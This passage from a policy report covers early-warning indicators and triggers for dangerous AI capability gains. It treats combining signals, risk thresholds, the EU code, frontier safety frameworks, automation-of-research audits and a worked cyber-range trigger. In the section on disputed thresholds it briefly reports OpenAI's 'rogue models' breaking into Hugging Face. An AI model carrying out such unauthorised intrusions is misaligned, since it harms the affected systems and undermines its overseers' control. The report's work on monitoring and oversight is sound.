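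DeepSeek was distilling its own model. It is harder to establish how much open-weight developers have gained from distilling their closed competitors' models. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). They did not prove it, and Z.ai, the model's developer, did not respond to a request for comment.

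If distillation is important, it will shorten the lag most for models that anyone can query. A developer cannot collect many answers from a model that only a few trusted organizations can use, so a restricted release may lengthen the lag as well as giving defenders early access. Closed developers are best placed to notice distillation, because it usually takes a great many queries, sometimes spread over many accounts. A government could ask them to report such campaigns in confidence and treat an increase as a sign that the next lag may be shorter.

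Limits on access to chips could widen the lag between open-weight and closed models. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, where companies develop the best open-weight models. American rules on exporting and renting out chips are meant to preserve that advantage, and they could slow Chinese developers down. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers may also have an advantage because they can train their models directly on feedback from their users. Axios reported that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 at first, giving it only to selected security partners. Similar delays by other developers would also lengthen the lag.

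Raschka's figures allow a rough estimate of how much Chinese developers shorten the lag between open-weight models and the closed frontier. The best American open-weight model on December 3, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so without the Chinese models the lag would have been about six months instead of three. By this measure, chip controls that stopped all Chinese open-weight releases would have roughly doubled defenders' preparation time, but only to half a year.

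## Combining indicators and tying them to action

Every indicator misses some kind of danger. Tracking training compute gave no warning of DeepSeek-V3, and near-miss reports will not reveal someone trying to build a weapon with an open-weight model. Combining several indicators can cover some of these gaps, but officials need a rule for what to do when the indicators conflict.

### Two signals instead of one

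In the earlier example, there was a 5% chance of a dangerous jump in any quarter. The indicator caught 80% of jumps and had a false alarm rate of 10%, so about 30% of its alarms were right. Suppose officials add a second indicator that is equally good and independent, meaning that an error in one does not make an error in the other more likely. They could raise an alarm only when both indicators signal, or whenever either does. Over 1,000 quarters, 50 of them with a jump, the results would be:

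| Rule | Jumps caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator | 40 (80%) | 95 | 30% |
| Both must signal | 32 (64%) | about 10 | 77% |
| Either is enough | 48 (96%) | about 181 | 21% |

With two independent indicators, requiring both to signal before raising an alarm cuts false alarms from 10% of quiet quarters to 1% (0.1 × 0.1). But it also lowers the chance of catching the jump from 80% to 64% (0.8 × 0.8), and it can delay the alarm. If one indicator moves five months before the event and the other two months before, the alarm comes two months before.

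Officials can match their response to the number of signals instead of choosing a single rule. When both indicators signal, the chance of a jump is 77%. When only one does, the chance is 9%. That is well below the 30% when officials track only one indicator and it signals, because the lack of a signal from the second indicator is evidence against a jump. For a measure that would prevent a loss of 100, officials should pay up to 77 after two signals but only about 9 after one. One signal might justify another test, and two might justify delaying a release.

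A third independent indicator of the same quality would help more. An alarm that requires any two of the three would catch 90% of jumps, and 63% of its alarms would be correct. Both figures are higher than for a single indicator. Adding indicators without such a rule makes false alarms more common. If officials watched ten and reacted to any of them, they would have at least one false alarm in 65% of quiet quarters.

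### Signals from the same source

These figures assume that the two indicators are independent, which is hard to achieve when both come from the same company or test. Suppose that half the time the second indicator repeats the first, and the rest of the time it is independent. Alarms that require both indicators are then right 41% of the time instead of 77%, and alarms that require only one catch 88% of jumps instead of 96%. If the two always agree, the second adds no information.

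AISI's first published tests of Claude Mythos Preview used an early version that was weaker than the one companies received. Ten more tests of that early version would probably also have underestimated the version companies received. Similarly, two figures on AI's share of research at one company may both depend on the same AI model's ratings, so they could share its errors.

Officials should look for signals that fail for different reasons, such as a government test, a grid operator's power readings and an incident report from a victim. Data on how people use a model after its release could be another. At a meeting with companies in July 2026, the EU AI Office discussed using such data to complement pre-release tests, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

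Another option is to test both what a model can do and what it tends to do. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the European Commission's research center, Vanschoren (2025) argues that a very capable model isn't necessarily dangerous and that a less capable one may still readily help with a cyberattack. Vanschoren proposes a "dual trigger" that adds safety benchmarks, which test for harmful outputs and behavior, to capability tests. To save money, evaluators would run the expensive safety tests only on models that pass a capability threshold or are meant for high-risk uses.

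This is a sensible use of limited staff, but because it requires both signals, a model just below the capability threshold may never get the safety test that would have shown the danger. Safety benchmarks are also less mature than capability benchmarks, as Vanschoren acknowledges.

### Triggers and key risk indicators

A trigger is an indicator reading, chosen in advance, that prompts a specified action. "Watch hacking scores closely" is not a trigger because it specifies neither a score nor the action that score would prompt.

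*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A key risk indicator is a measurable stand-in for a risk, such as a model's score on a set of tasks. A key control indicator measures how well the protections work, such as how often users get around a model's safeguards. Each risk indicator is paired with a control indicator. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach its own, and development stops until it does.

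Both thresholds depend on a risk tolerance, the level of risk that society will accept. In the paper's fictional example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, requires a certain level of security against theft to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. Fixing any two of the risk tolerance, the capability threshold and the security threshold determines the third. If the tolerance is 1% and the company cannot improve its security, it has to limit the model's capability.

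Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the risk tolerance, as they do in aviation, where catastrophic failures must occur less than once per billion flight hours. To connect a benchmark to that tolerance, they suggest asking experts which tasks a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of a successful attack by, say, 10 percentage points. They admit such links are still hard to quantify. A wrong link would make the threshold precise but misleading, so officials should publish the experts' range of answers with it.

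Many triggers fail because the action they call for is vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one developer 6% for its control indicators. The developer had promised "rigorous security protocols" for models with frontier capabilities but had not defined "rigorous". The developer had also scored each risk before and after protections, on a scale up to 64, without saying what score would be too high.

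### Triggers in the EU code

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, uses triggers at two stages. Companies that sign it choose "trigger points" for quick, mostly automated tests throughout a model's life. These points can depend on time, training compute, stage of development, or new access to users or tools. Worrying test results then trigger a broader assessment.

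Companies also define measurable risk tiers based mainly on capability, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They describe the protections each tier would require and estimate when their models will reach the next one. They must leave a safety margin for tests that underestimate a model and for protections that fail. If the risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, a company must act before going further, which can mean restricting the model or withdrawing it from the market.

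According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the chapter's minimum standard goes far beyond current industry practice. The estimates of when a company will reach the next tier are especially useful to a monitoring office because they give it time to prepare. But each company defines its own tiers, so the same tier at two companies may not mean the same danger.

The experts who led the drafting also warned that nobody at the AI Office was responsible for tracking frontier AI developments and working out what they meant for the Office. They recommended a technical foresight unit. Without one, the Office would depend heavily on companies to tell it when their own triggers were out of date.

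### A disputed threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold before deploying it. At the higher "Critical" threshold, the framework also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release the model.

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, experts disagreed about whether the models had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network as saying that if the breach did not meet the threshold, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Another commentator thought Critical might require a more severe flaw, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of a computer's operating system. If experts can still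 dispute whether a trigger was met after such an event, the trigger is too vague to start a response quickly.

OpenAI has since announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking capability in a newer model. "Cannot rule out" is a better standard for early warning than "has shown", because a test result is only a lower bound on a model's ability. It will cause more false alarms, so it works best when the first response takes few resources.

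### RAND's monitoring set

Sarma and colleagues concluded in their April 2026 review for RAND, an American research organization, that governments have no real-time indicators that would give early warning of rapid capability gains. They suggest tracking five areas:

| Area | What to track | What it would help to show |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on new problems | Tests that models cannot pass by memorizing | Whether current methods are enough for general reasoning |
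| AI R&D automation | Share of research tasks automated, and AI's part in new research directions | Whether AI is speeding up its own development |
| Economic usefulness | Productivity and depth of adoption | How quickly capability affects the economy |
| Investment in compute | Cost of training runs, and the gains from larger ones | Whether larger runs still pay off |
| Sensitive capabilities | Tests related to national security | Whether models can carry out operations as well as describe them |

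Sarma and colleagues also propose a dashboard that combines public trends with companies' test results and data on AI agents in critical work. If progress is very fast, they expect forecasting to resemble quantitative finance, with several statistical models processing many kinds of frequently updated data and analysts adjusting the results. Companies hold much of the best data, so Sarma and colleagues want them to start recording it now in standard formats they could later share securely.

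The plan describes well what is missing, but most of it is a research agenda. It also shows how quickly a list of indicators becomes outdated. The review's table describes models as well below experts on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with visual puzzles, but another chapter reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored about 85% in February 2026.

The review warns against automatic "trip wires", but it does recommend triggers for reassessing plans. One is AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own, and another is AI substantially automating more than 50% of AI research. If either happened, planners would have to revise any plan that assumed slow progress.

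The second trigger needs a definition of "substantially". By Anthropic's August figures, the company would be below the 50% trigger if only work that Claude led counted (26%), but above it if collaboration also counted (over 90%).

### Automation metrics without limits

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, observe that Anthropic and OpenAI have both published metrics on the automation of their research, but neither has proposed thresholds at which those metrics would trigger limits. Anthropic has a separate threshold for a dramatic acceleration of overall progress, but a rise in the share of work that Claude leads from 26% to 60%, for example, would not trigger any specific response.

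Setting such limits is difficult. The paper cites a survey of 25 AI researchers, 14 of whom ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. Some doubted that anyone could set an effective limit, and one argued that the more concrete a limit is, the less it relates to the underlying danger.

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing whether people still understand the research they are responsible for. An independent auditor would pick a piece of research, such as a change to how a model is trained, and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they could not, they would have to stop developing it until they could. After repeated failures, the team would be suspended from releasing anything.

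An audit of this kind is tied to a clear action, and a company cannot pass it by changing how it counts automated tasks. But it measures human oversight, not the pace of progress. A team could understand all its work and still be improving its models several times faster than before, so a government would need a separate trigger for action when progress accelerates.

### Whether to fix triggers in advance

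Triggers are best set early, mainly because the days before a release are a bad time to decide what counts as dangerous. By then the company has spent heavily on the model and competitors may be close behind, so staff have strong reasons to decide that a worrying score is acceptable. If the trigger is already in writing, others can see that staff are relaxing the standard. Setting triggers early also saves time, since officials can agree on the response and prepare it in advance.

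One objection is that developers can avoid setting off a known trigger by testing half-heartedly. Outside testing reduces this problem, but self-improvement was the only risk category in the GPT-5.5 safety report with no outside evaluator, according to the forum post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*.

Triggers also go out of date. Anthropic issued four versions of its safety policy between September 2023 and May 2025. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, was the fifth version in less than five months. One of those updates revised a threshold for chemical and biological weapons. A company may revise its policy often because it is learning, but frequent revision also gives it more chances to loosen a limit it is about to reach.

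A strict commitment may not last either. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed a model that passed a capability threshold to be deployed only with specified safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with a policy built around a safety roadmap and regular risk reports. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow, but warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

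A government can avoid most of these problems by making only minor steps automatic, such as a second test, a confidential warning to defenders or a meeting within three days. For major steps, the trigger should require a named official to decide by a deadline and record the reasons. The official can then allow for unforeseen circumstances but cannot simply ignore the reading.

### A worked trigger

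Suppose a government wants warning of models that could take over a defended hospital network. Its evaluators build a private cyber range with an active security team. They turn off a model's safeguards and measure the average share of steps it completes over ten attempts. Experts judge that a model averaging 50% would be dangerous. The government sets the trigger at 40%, because AISI once raised a model's success rate by nearly 10 points just by improving its scaffold.

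Evaluators run the test on each model before wide internal use, again before release, and then every three months, because better tools can make an existing model more capable. A new model scores 46%.

| Day | Step | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The model scores 46% | Government evaluators |
| 2 | The developer and the national cyber agency receive the result, and hospitals start urgent repairs | Government evaluators and the cyber agency |
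| 14 | A second test ends, using a different range and scaffold | An outside evaluator |
| 17 | An official decides whether to seek a restricted release and records the reasons | A named official |
| 30 | Any restriction takes effect, and selected defenders get access to the model | The developer |

The outside evaluator also reads a random sample of the test records and confirms that both teams tested the right version of the model. If the two tests were independent and as accurate as the indicators in the first example, the chance of a real danger would be about 30% after the first result. It would rise to 77% if the second test gave the same result and fall to 9% if it did not. At 9%, the official would probably let the release go ahead while the hospitals finished their repairs.

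The hospitals should start repairs without waiting for the official's decision. If repairs take four months and an equally capable open-weight model appears four months after the first result, hospitals that start on day 2 will finish at about the time the model appears, while a start on day 30 would leave them exposed for about a month.

A similar trigger might have worked in early 2026, since Claude Opus 4.6 could already complete half the steps in The Last Ones. If AISI had tested it on release in February with a trigger at 40% of the steps, officials would have had about two months' warning before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But this is only one case, and a good threshold is easy to choose after seeing the results.

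#### Review and retirement

The government should review the trigger every six months. Under the EU code, companies should reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months, but at the current rate time horizons grow about tenfold in a year. The government should also review the trigger immediately if a serious near miss shows that the test left something out, or if a new kind of tool makes the range unrealistic.

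Officials will not be able to judge the trigger by its record alone. With a 5% chance of a jump each quarter, there is about a 66% chance of no jump in two years. They can also run the test on older models whose abilities are now well known, and compare scores on public and private tasks to see whether developers are training for the test.

Evaluators should start building a replacement for a test when the best model scores about 70% on it, because a hard cyber range can take five months to build. They should run both tests on the same models at least once, to link the old results to the new. They can retire the old test once it is saturated, but any restriction it triggered should stay in force until an official reviews the evidence and lifts it. Otherwise, a developer could escape the restriction just because its models had become too good for the test.
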